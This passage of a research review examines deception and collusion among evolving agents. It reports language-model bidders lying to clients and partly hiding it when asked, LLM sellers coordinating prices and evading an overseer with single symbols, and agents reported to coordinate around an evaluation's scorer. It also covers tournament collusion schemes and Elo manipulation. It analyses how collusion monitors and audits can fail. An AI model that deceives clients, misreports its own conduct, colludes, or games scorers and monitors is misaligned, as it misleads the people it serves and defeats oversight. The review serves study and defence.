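The researchers suggest simple checks, such as comparing the reported edits with a version history and running the validation commands. Their existing empty-environment test would catch some useless commands before publication.

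### Bidders that oversell themselves

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents misreport their abilities when they compete for work and can revise their strategies. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's contract. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but would charge $6,500. Neither can meet the client's terms, so both have a reason to lie. The client sees only the bidders' statements, while an auditor also sees their true abilities.

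Six language models each played the first bidder. After a five-round session, the agent reflected on the outcome and rewrote its instructions once. The table shows the results when the instructions did not mention deception. The deception rate is the share of contests in which the bidder made at least one false claim.

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Deception rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
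| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% |

When the instructions allowed deception, win rates rose from 0–12% to 24–56%. Deception rates stayed at 90–98%.

More frequent lying cannot explain most of the increase in wins, because the agents were already lying in most contests before they revised anything. Across the six models in the table, the average deception rate rose only from 88% to 94%, while the average win rate rose from 6% to 37%. The agents may have learned to lie more convincingly or to write better bids.

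The starting win rates are also odd. They match a separate test in which each bidder submitted one proposal. No model won more than 12% of those contests in either position, even though the client was told to choose one of the two bidders, so most contests apparently had no winner. Some of the later increase in win rates may therefore reflect a change in how contests ended.

Ying and colleagues then compared three kinds of guidance for the revision, using 10 scenarios and three models, all with permission to deceive. Neutral guidance asked the agent to reflect freely, honesty guidance told it not to lie, and deception guidance encouraged it to win at all costs. Gemini won every contest after honesty guidance, and Kimi won 90% after deception guidance, so agents could win under either.

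According to one study, deception has the advantage of carrying over to new tasks. The study tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won 67% with an honesty-guided one, a difference of three contests out of nine.

The agents guided toward honesty also made false claims. By the auditor's count, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 per session after honesty guidance, compared with about 3.7 after neutral guidance, though in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign of the extra rhetorical effort that honesty demands, but their measure counts deceptive claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a truthful strategy would carry over.

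Asking the agents whether they had lied would not have been a reliable check. They acknowledged all the deception the auditor found after neutral or honesty guidance, but after deception guidance Gemini and Qwen did not acknowledge about 30% of it, often describing it instead as a legitimate tactic.

### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare agent that does something else will do worse. Let E(X, Y) be the payoff to an agent using strategy X against one using Y. Deception, D, is stable if every alternative H satisfies one of these conditions:

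- E(D, D) > E(H, D), or
- E(D, D) = E(H, D) and E(D, H) > E(H, H).

Testing this requires a population of liars with an occasional honest bidder, so that their payoffs can be compared. The arena did not allow this comparison because even the unrevised agents lied in at least 84% of contests. It also had no selection. The researchers stopped after one revision to avoid the effects of long-term drift, but stability is a claim about the long term.

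The payoffs might also change as lying became more common. A client who kept hiring bidders that missed their deadlines would start to trust their promises less. The client in the arena couldn't learn this way, because each contest ended when the client chose a winner, and nobody did the work.

GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor. It seems to be an accurate auditor. In a sample of 50 sessions, it agreed closely with human experts on which turns contained deception (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts also chose the same winner as the client 96% of the time. A bigger concern is that every agent adapted to the same client, so some of what they learned may be specific to GPT-4o. The arena's results support the narrower conclusion that revising strategies does not make agents honest when lying carries no penalty.

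### Misreporting to one's own agent

People can also gain by giving false information to an agent that works for them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied users who let learning software make repeated decisions for them, as advertisers do in online auctions. Each user tells an agent what the outcomes are worth to them. The agent learns to do about as well, on average, as if it had always taken the single action that turned out best in hindsight.

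Users can sometimes do better by giving their agents a false report than by telling them the truth. The false report changes how a user's agent plays, and the other agents may adapt in ways that benefit that user.

One of their examples is a variant of matching pennies, in which the row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ. Their payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

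| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Bottom | −1, 3 | 1, −1 |

If both users report truthfully, their agents play Top two thirds of the time and Left two fifths of the time, on average. The row user earns 1/5 per round. Now suppose the row user tells the agent that matching on Top and Left is worth 1 instead of 2. The row agent still plays Top two thirds of the time, but the column agent now plays Left half the time. The row user's true payoff rises to

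(2/3)(½·2 − ½·1) + (1/3)(−½·1 + ½·1) = 1/3.

If both users manipulate their agents, and each chooses the best false report given the other's, each earns the same as if both had told the truth.

In other games, manipulation leaves everyone worse off. Kolumbus and Nisan consider two firms whose agents choose how much to produce, each with a true cost of 1/2 per unit. With truthful reports, each firm earns 1/36. A firm that tells its agent the cost is 3/8 earns 1/32, about 12% more, because its agent produces more and the rival's agent cuts back. If both firms misreport, they settle on a reported cost of 2/5 and each earns 1/50, 28% less than with truthful reports.

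Inspecting the agents would not reveal this kind of misreporting, because each agent pursues the utility function it was given. False utilities could also evolve without a user choosing them. If agents inherit their internal rewards, as in the capture-the-flag population, selection acts on the true payoff and would favour any distorted reward that increased that payoff.

### When does an audit deter lying?

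A designer who can check some reports can make lying unprofitable. Suppose a false report gains an agent g, and an audit takes place with probability p. The audit exposes the lie, cancels the gain and imposes a penalty F. The agent keeps the gain with probability 1 − p and pays the penalty with probability p, so lying pays when

(1 − p)g > pF.

For a gain of 10 and an audit probability of 0.1, the left side is 9 and the right side is 0.1F, so the penalty must exceed 90. Auditing half of all reports would lower this threshold to 10, while auditing 1% would raise it to 990. If agents kept the gain even when audited, the penalty at p = 0.1 would have to exceed 100.

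If g and F are measured in fitness, selection favours lying whenever it raises fitness on average, even if the agents don't know this formula.

Errors in the audit raise the required penalty. If an audit exposes a lie with probability d and wrongly convicts an honest agent with probability f, lying is more profitable than honesty when

(1 − pd)g > p(d − f)F.

With g = 10, p = 0.1, d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the penalty must exceed about 123 to deter misreporting. At that level, honest agents would lose an average of 0.6 per report to mistaken penalties. Heavier penalties make up for weak detection, but they also increase honest agents' losses.

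The designer can also reduce g by giving self-reports less weight in the score. Halving the gain halves the penalty needed to deter lying.

### Why new identities limit the penalty

A penalty works only if the agent can't escape it. If an agent can abandon its identity and register again, the most it can lose is the cost of a new identity plus whatever advantage its old record had over a new one. Raising the penalty above that amount has no further effect.

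Suppose these losses come to 20. The example above requires a penalty of 90, so lying still brings in an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 per report. If the effective penalty is capped at F, the designer has to audit more than g/(g + F) of all reports to deter lying, which in this example is one third instead of one tenth.

EvoMap gives each newly registered identity 200 credits, as many as an agent earns from ten promotions, and a default reputation of 50 out of 100. Under the published formula, an agent whose reputation fell from 50 to zero would lose at most 2.9 GDI points and could recover them by registering again. Understating the size of an edit gained up to 4.2 points in the researchers' test.

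If newcomers started with a low reputation, agents would lose more by abandoning an established identity. But this would also burden honest newcomers, and in an evolving population every offspring is a newcomer. If offspring start with a clean record, a lineage sheds its penalties whenever it reproduces, but if they inherit the parent's record, the honest offspring of a dishonest parent start at a disadvantage.

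### Reputation penalties in marketplaces

Marketplaces often cannot audit sellers' claims directly, but they do receive complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed a complaint-based penalty for language-model agents that write product listings. In their simulated market, agents told to be honest still fabricated product features in 63% to 80% of listings when under pressure to compete, and rewording the instruction didn't solve the problem.

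The simplest penalty would reduce a seller's reputation in proportion to complaints. But satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, so honest sellers would suffer too. Misled buyers may also be less likely to question a trusted seller, in which case a highly rated liar would get off lightly. The penalty that Yang and colleagues propose, called CARP, addresses both problems:

P = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

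Here r is the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the complaint rate, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. The threshold τ, about 7.5% in the experiments, exempts the complaints that an honest seller would receive. The term λr increases the penalty for trusted sellers. The researchers set λ to about 3.6, assuming that misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. A platform can't observe that ratio, so it would have to estimate or assume it.

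The researchers tested the penalty with four language models and 30 competing merchants per market. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under three established reputation rules and 91% under a constant penalty. CARP also had the best combined result for harm to consumers and losses to honest sellers on all four models.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest merchants' sales. On its own, it barely changed how much those merchants lied. They became more honest only when the researchers added a short note after each drop in reputation, prompting the agent to reconsider its recent changes. A generic note with the same timing had no effect. With a version of the first note that stayed in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

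Selection might make the note unnecessary. If sales determined which merchants were copied, dishonest merchants would become rarer even without connecting their losses to their lies. Yang and colleagues did not test this, since their merchants stayed in the market throughout.

A dishonest merchant can exploit the threshold by fabricating just enough to keep complaints at τ. The researchers calculate that this merchant would mislead 2.3% of buyers in their standard setting. The share rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common. When the researchers told a language model to exploit the threshold, it fabricated far too much and lost its reputation, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers.

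The method depends on buyers discovering false claims and complaining about them. It does not address false complaints from rivals or claims that nobody can check, and Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work. A merchant that could re-register under a new name would also escape much of the penalty.

In an evolving population, the penalty can weaken as lying becomes more common. The platform estimates the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. If dishonest sellers spread before the platform adjusts its estimate, complaints about them start to look normal and the threshold rises.

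## How do agents collude to win matches, and does collusion survive selection?

When fitness comes from match results, an agent's score depends partly on how its opponents play. A group can exploit this by having some members lose to others on purpose. Researchers have studied this tactic mostly in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which is simple enough for them to calculate the group's gain exactly.

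### The game and the secret handshake

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting scores more in a single round, whatever the other player does. In the iterated version, the same players meet for many rounds and remember earlier moves, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s.

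The players cannot talk, but they can use their opening moves as a password. The economist Arthur Robson described this idea in 1990 and called it a secret handshake. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version, a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If its opponent does the same, the program cooperates for the rest of the match. Otherwise it always defects.

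The handshake allows cooperation to take hold in a population of defectors. In a 200-round match, two handshakers earn 598 points each, while two defectors earn 200 each. Meeting a defector costs a handshaker very little, since it earns 199 and the defector earns 204. If handshakers have share g of the population, they do better than defectors when

598g + 199(1 − g) > 204g + 200(1 − g),

which is true once g exceeds about 0.25%. A designer who wants cooperation would welcome this result. But if the matches are supposed to measure skill, the same password lets a group decide in advance who wins.

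### Southampton's entries in 2004

In a 2004 tournament marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's first, a team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs that recognised one another by a fixed sequence of 5 to 10 opening moves. Once two of them had recognised each other, one (the master) defected in every round and the other (the slave) cooperated, so the master earned 5 points a round and the slave earned nothing. If an opponent failed the recognition test, the Southampton programs defected against it to keep its score down.

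Suppose a master plays 200 opponents, of which 40 are slaves and the other 160 yield 2.8 points a round. Its average is

(40 × 5 + 160 × 2.8) / 200 = 3.24.

An equally skilled outsider earns only 1 point a round from the slaves, because they defect and its best reply is to defect too. Its average is

(40 × 1 + 160 × 2.8) / 200 = 2.44.

Without the slaves, the master and the outsider would both average 2.8. With them, the master gains 0.44 and the outsider loses 0.36, so almost half of the master's lead comes from the slaves lowering everyone else's scores.

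Slaves can also make up for a master's weak play. Fourteen slaves among the 200 opponents would let a master that earns only 2.5 points a round from ordinary opponents overtake outsiders who earn 2.8 from one another.

Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the results of the main league, which they entered themselves:

| Rank | Program | Entrant | Score |
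|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | GRIM | Standard program | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |

Matches averaged 200 rounds, so the winner earned about 2.6 points a round and the best program outside the group about 2.3.

Accounts differ on the size of the group. Slany and Kienreich count 112 Southampton programs among 223 entries, but are not sure that all of them worked together. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, give 60 programs among 233 entries. The scores fit the smaller group better. GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent first defects and defects from then on, earned about 503 points per round in total across its opponents. If colluders held it to 1 point each and no other program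 yielded more than 3, at most 83 of the 223 programs colluded against it.

### Was it cheating?

The tournament allowed participants to submit several programs, but Glynatsi and Knight quote a critic who objected that the Southampton strategy "violates the spirit of the Prisoner's Dilemma", because the two prisoners are not supposed to communicate. Slany and Kienreich answer that the call for participation explicitly allowed cooperating strategies.

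They were hardly neutral, since they had tried the same thing on a larger scale. They submitted a master called the Emperor with 11,110 clones, but the organisers admitted only one clone. They estimate that 100 more clones would have raised their best master's score from 96,291 to 196,291, well ahead of Southampton. Over 200 rounds, each clone would have given the master 1,000 points and each other player 200. The estimate assumes that the organisers would have let them add clones without letting Southampton do the same.

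The obvious defence is a rule against multiple entries, and in 2005 the organisers ran a separate league with one program per team. Such a rule stops groups that enter openly, but it also turns away honest entrants with several good ideas, and it doesn't stop people from entering under false identities. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich had also entered a master and a slave in the name of an invented Romanian student, using a free email account and deliberate spelling mistakes. The organisers apparently didn't notice. In the main league in 2005, which still allowed groups, another of their masters took first place with 20 slaves.

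### Why slaves die out

A tournament rewards only the winner, so the slaves' low scores don't matter. In an evolving population, the slaves must also earn enough to leave copies. The table applies the replicator rule to the example above, starting with 2.5% masters and 20% slaves. It assumes that slaves cooperate with one another and that masters earn 2.8 from everyone except slaves.

| Generation | Masters | Slaves | Others | Points per round, master | Points per round, others |
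|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 3.24 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 84.2% | 3.07 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 89.4% | 2.93 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 0.9% | 93.7% | 2.82 | 2.78 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 0.1% | 94.4% | 2.80 | 2.80 |

The slaves start out scoring about 1.4 points a round, far below the average, and have almost vanished by generation 4. The masters roughly double their share of the population, then lose their advantage because they have no slaves left to exploit. Li and colleagues say the Southampton scheme fails under selection for the same reason.

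This protects a population only if selection runs for several generations. An operator who scores the agents once and deploys the winner would get the 2004 result. The masters also keep the share they gained while the slaves lasted.

### How space can preserve the scheme

The scheme can survive if a single program can play both roles. In Li and colleagues' model, every member of the group starts as a master, and in each generation a master becomes a slave with probability 0.7. Copies of masters replace the slaves that die out, and most of those copies become slaves too. The supply of slaves therefore depends on how well the masters do.

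The model also places the programs on a grid. Each one plays its eight neighbours, and the highest scorer in a neighbourhood then takes over the site. Suppose a block of group members sits among Tit for Tat players, with matches of 50 rounds. A master earns 231 points from a slave, 146 from another master and 56 from a Tit for Tat player. A master on the edge of the block, with four slaves, one other master and three Tit for Tat players around it, earns

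4 × 231 + 146 + 3 × 56 = 1,238.

A Tit for Tat player surrounded by other Tit for Tat players earns 8 × 150 = 1,200. A master with four slaves earns more than this, so the block expands. With three slaves, the master earns 1,153, and the block can keep its territory but not grow.

In simulations on a 200 × 200 grid, the group started with 20% of the sites and came to dominate each of six well-known strategies within 200 generations. Against Tit for Tat, its numbers fell sharply at first and recovered only after small clusters had formed.

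The result depends on local winner-take-all selection. A master and a slave earn 5 points a round between them, while two cooperators earn 6, so exploitation lowers the group's total score. It is an advantage only where one very high score counts for more than two good ones. The model also fixes the probability of becoming a slave. If that probability could evolve, a variant that never became a slave would probably spread inside the group until the group ran out of slaves.

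### Groups that cooperate instead

Under proportional selection, a group does better if its members cooperate with one another and nobody plays the slave. Suppose such a group has share g of a well-mixed population. Members earn 3 points a round from one another and defect against outsiders, for 1 point each. Outsiders earn 2.8 from one another. The group grows when

3g + (1 − g) > 2.8(1 − g) + g,

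or when g is above about 47%. Slany and Kienreich get a threshold of exactly one half for outsiders who earn 3 from one another. This is the kind of tipping point that Lin and colleagues expected for adversarial variants. A small hostile group loses more from its wars with outsiders than it gains from cooperation, but a group near half the population can take over.

The threshold depends on how often members meet each other, so clustering lowers it. Dividing a population into islands may lower it too, because one agent's descendants can become a local majority long before they are common overall.

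A group that treats outsiders normally is slightly ahead at any size, because its members earn 3 from one another and 2.8 from everyone else. But at 10% of the population its advantage is less than 1%, so it would spread slowly.

### Imitating the signal

Other agents can imitate a fixed password. An imitator plays the two-move handshake and then defects for the rest of the match, while a simple handshaker keeps cooperating. Over 200 rounds, the imitator earns 994 points and the handshaker earns 4, whereas two handshakers earn 598 each. Imitators therefore spread through a population of handshakers until most matches are between two imitators, who earn 202 each, and the population returns to mutual defection.

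A group of equals can protect itself by withdrawing cooperation after the first defection. An imitator that defects then earns 206 points from a member, instead of the 598 it would get by cooperating. A slave cannot use this defence because its master also defects, so it cannot distinguish its master from an imitator that knows the password.

Slany and Kienreich addressed this problem in CosaNostra, a group whose masters are called Godfathers and whose slaves are called Hitmen. The two programs repeat the handshake throughout the match, with the Godfather cooperating once while the Hitman defects once. The Godfather then plays two moves that encode the length of the next interval, which can be 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds. If the next handshake doesn't come exactly on time, the Hitman defects for the rest of the match. The repeated signals lower the Godfather's average score against each Hitman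 from 5 points a round to roughly 4.6.

Designers could also use this weakness to test for collusion. If they learn the password, they can enter a probe agent that plays it and see which agents start to lose on purpose. The probe would miss a group that changes its signals, and it would wrongly flag agents that cooperate with everyone unless the designers compared its results with an ordinary opponent's.

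### When ordinary play looks like collusion

The single-entry league of 2005 shows how easily such a test could mislead. OmegaTitForTat came a close second to a program called APavlov. Slany and Kienreich found two programs near the bottom that kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected. The two programs did not do this with standard opponents, so APavlov looked like a hidden master with two slaves.

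But the same two programs also cooperated with OmegaTitForTat, whose programmers knew they had not arranged this. Both leading programs contained routines for recovering from accidental defections, and those routines happened to produce the moves that made the weak programs cooperate. Slany and Kienreich concluded that APavlov had most likely not colluded, and that observers can't prove a program colluded if the moves that trigger the cooperation are reasonable in themselves.

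They also prove that no algorithm can detect collusion in general. They define a pair of programs as colluding if, after a given number of moves, one defects and the other cooperates for a given number of further moves. An algorithm that could decide this for every pair could also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

The proof has limited practical relevance because it covers programs that may run forever. A tournament match has a fixed number of rounds, so the organisers can run it and observe what the programs do. Their main difficulty is deciding whether that behaviour is collusion. Under the proof's own definition, a program that always defects colludes with any program that always cooperates, even if the programs' authors have never met.

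### Easy draws between co-evolving players

Players can also come to collude without anyone designing them to. In a game that allows draws, two co-evolving players can both survive by steering towards easy draws, and neither has to improve. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair discussed this risk in the 1990s, in work on a backgammon program that learned by playing against versions of itself. Backgammon leaves little room for such collusion, because it has no draws and the dice keep creating new positions.

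If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the average score in any set of matches is ½, so players who always draw have average fitness. Their share stays the same under the replicator rule, and they are safe wherever selection removes only the lowest scorers. A designer could make draws less attractive by giving 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Colluders would then switch to taking turns winning, which would average 1.5 points each per match instead of the 1 they would get by drawing. The new rule would also penalise honest players who draw because they are evenly matched.

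### Language-model agents that fix prices

Most of the recent evidence on collusion that nobody designed comes from markets. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had ten language models, five sellers and five buyers, trade metal over 30 rounds. Each round, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They told the sellers to maximise profit and let them message one another, but did not suggest coordinating.

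In other versions, the researchers removed the messages, added an overseer that read them, or added a note in which the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor margins.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
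| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could exchange messages coordinated more and asked for higher prices, but they earned less in total. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests that they made about 43 of a possible 150 sales, compared with 79 for sellers without messages. The confidence intervals for profit overlap, so the loss is uncertain, but the experiment gives no sign that coordination raised profit. If fitness had been based on profit, these averages would have favoured the sellers without messages.

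The overseer lowered prices, but only when the sellers were not under pressure. When it detected clear collusion, it limited all sellers to messages of five characters. Some then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which the researchers interpret as further attempts to coordinate prices.

A LessWrong post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes a similar auction with thirteen models and an optional chat channel. The share of games with strong signs of illegal coordination ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The only judge was OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the models tested, and it based its judgments on what agents wrote and did in the game logs. The post does not report how much prices rose.

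Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In a pricing game, holding a high price resembles cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and undercutting resembles defection, except that cooperation makes customers pay more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compared two prompts, neither of which told agents to collude. One stressed long-run profit, and the other added that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first prompt and sometimes exceeded what a monopolist would charge.

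Since wording has such a large effect, an instruction might also prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. Mixing models of different sizes worked less reliably, because the smaller model could end up following the larger one's high price.

### Would selection favour price-fixing?

These experiments had no selection. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer, using an optimiser that revised the agents' instructions over three rounds. Agents with the original instructions had unstable prices and colluded only on average. With the revised instructions, they kept prices steadier, split the profit more evenly, and earned closer to the monopoly level. The behaviour also carried over to market settings that the optimiser had not used.

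An optimiser that improves both agents' profits should preserve collusion that benefits both. Selection between rivals may not, because when two agents in the same market compete for places in the next generation, the one that undercuts gains customers at its partner's expense and can displace it. Colluding pairs do better if selection compares whole markets, or if the agents retaliate quickly enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

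If agents inherit their prompts and more profitable agents leave more copies, selection could remove an instruction against collusion, just as it could remove a safety filter that lowers profit. To prevent this, a designer would have to keep the instruction outside the part of the prompt that can change.

### Detecting collusion from actions and from messages

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had coordinated around how an evaluation's scorer worked. Those agents were not an evolving population, but investigators of one would face the same choice between using the agents' messages to one another and using their actions as evidence.

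Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, compared the two. They gave teams of language-model agents a shared task, such as dividing up software tickets, with a known reward for every possible outcome. For each agent, they calculated its regret, which is the reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it did earn. A coalition's advantage is then

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

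If coalition members fell 1 point short of their best choices and the others fell 4 points short, the coalition's advantage would be 3 points. A language-model judge rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 5.

The researchers tested 19 models by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. They ran each model ten times with the channel and ten times without it. With the channel, the judge's scores rose by 0.51 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but this may have been due to chance (interval −0.52 to 1.19). Eleven of the 19 models showed some gain in advantage. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least eleven models would show a gain about a third of the time.

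The paper's main text describes these results as mostly hidden collusion, in which agents gain an advantage without incriminating messages. The significance tests in its appendix support the opposite description, because on average the private channel had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote than on their performance. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain a significant advantage in a longer test of 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it for that test because it already stood out.

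Even the rise in the judge's scores is hard to interpret. On one scale, explicit coalition coordination or secrecy scores a 4, so ordinary planning in a private channel might get a high score. In a sample of 36 conversations, the judge's ranking agreed fairly well with human raters' ranking on the simplest of three scales (a rank correlation of 0.67) and less well on the other two (0.37 and 0.42). The private channel also gave the pair more chances to communicate, which could help them for innocent reasons.

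Neither method would be enough in an evolving population. A judge that reads messages cannot detect agents that coordinate through inherited behaviour. Regret can reveal an advantage without messages, but calculating it requires a known reward for each alternative choice and a list of suspected members. Family trees could supply that list, since relatives are the most likely partners. A designer could then compare how agents play against relatives with how they play against strangers. In the 2004 tournament, this comparison would have immediately exposed the slaves, which cooperated with masters and defected against everyone else. But agents that merely work well with similar agents might show the same pattern.

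Nakamura and colleagues also tested a defence in which a monitor read the private channel and posted any coalition plans on the public board. Among agents instructed to maximise the coalition's reward, this cut the coalition's average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 paired runs. The researchers give no false-alarm rate, which matters because they told the monitor to count any private agreement about who takes which task as a coalition plan, even if it helps the whole team. The monitor also has to find the channel and understand the messages in it, and the sellers that switched to single symbols had already made that harder.

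## Can ratings be moved by adding copies of an agent?

A group can raise one member's rating without anyone losing on purpose. Most ratings average an agent's results over the opponents it met, so they depend on how many copies of each opponent the population contains. Adding copies of the right agent can therefore change the ranking.

### How Elo works

Elo, the chess rating used in the capture-the-flag population, gives each agent *i* a single number rᵢ. The predicted probability that *i* beats *j* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

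p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. After each match, the system compares the result S (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the prediction and updates the rating:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + η(S − p̂ᵢⱼ),

where η is usually 16 or 32. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. With η = 32, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. After many matches, the ratings settle where each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

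Elo assumes that strength is a single number. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. It cannot represent a cycle such as rock-paper-scissors, in which each agent beats one opponent and loses to the other.

Cycles also occur among strong agents. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. The AlphaGo version that used its value network beat the version that used its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs gave the value version only a 41% chance of beating the policy version.

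### What an extra copy does

In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, agent A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. All three have an Elo rating of 0. Adding a second copy of C gives A two opponents that usually beat it and B two that it usually beats. They report that A's rating falls to −63 and B's rises to +63, while both copies of C stay at 0.

Their own condition for settled ratings gives slightly larger changes, about −72 and +72. The table extends that calculation to more copies, assuming every agent plays every other agent equally often.

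| Copies of C | Rating of A | Rating of B | Elo's predicted chance that A beats B | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | −72 | +72 | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | −183 | +183 | 11% | 90% |
| 10 | −257 | +257 | 5% | 90% |
| Very many | −382 | +382 | 1% | 90% |

The attack works only because the agents form a cycle. If a single number described each agent's strength, the old ratings would still predict every result correctly after the copying, so the gaps between them would not change. Copies of a weak opponent therefore help an agent only if it beats that opponent more often than their ratings predict.

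Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a version of Elo that gives each agent extra numbers to capture cycles. It predicted the Go results much better, giving the value version a 72% chance of beating the policy version. But its main rating is still an average over the population, so adding copies of an agent can change it.

### Why selection makes the problem worse

In a chess league, someone has to enter the extra copies, but an evolving population makes them as a matter of course.

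Suppose the designer of the four-agent population above replaces the lowest-rated agent with a copy of the highest-rated one. A has the lowest rating, so the designer removes it, even though it beats B 90% of the time. This leaves two copies of B and two of C. B wins 90% of its matches against C and soon takes over the population. With one copy of each agent, all three would have had the same rating, and the designer would have had no reason to remove A rather than B or C.

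An attacker who wants B to spread can therefore add a copy of C, which requires one extra identity. Unlike the slaves in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, this copy doesn't have to sacrifice its own score. Its rating stays at 0, and its matches would pass a check for suspicious play.

Copied tasks can also affect which skills a population develops. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated models with several independent skills and added a new model only when it would rank first. Over 32 trials, when Elo ratings determined the ranking, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the initial prompts tested most. Their skills stayed more balanced when the researchers used their own ratings, which discount redundant prompts.

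A rating method is clone-invariant if adding a copy of an agent leaves every existing rating unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' solution, called Nash averaging, rates agents against a specially chosen mix of opponents instead of the population as it stands. It starts by converting each win probability into log-odds:

Aᵢⱼ = ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)).

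An even match has log-odds of 0, and a 90% chance of winning has log-odds of about 2.2. Two imaginary players then each choose a mix of agents, and each tries to get the better average log-odds against the other's mix. A mix that no other mix can beat on average is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the one with maximum entropy). With p* as the weights in that mix, an agent's rating is

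nᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ p*ⱼ.

In the cycle of three, each agent gets a weight of 1/3 and a rating of 0. When a second C joins, the two copies get 1/6 each. A's rating is then

(1/3)(2.2) − (1/6)(2.2) − (1/6)(2.2) = 0,

the same as before. The copies share C's old weight, so adding more of them has no effect.

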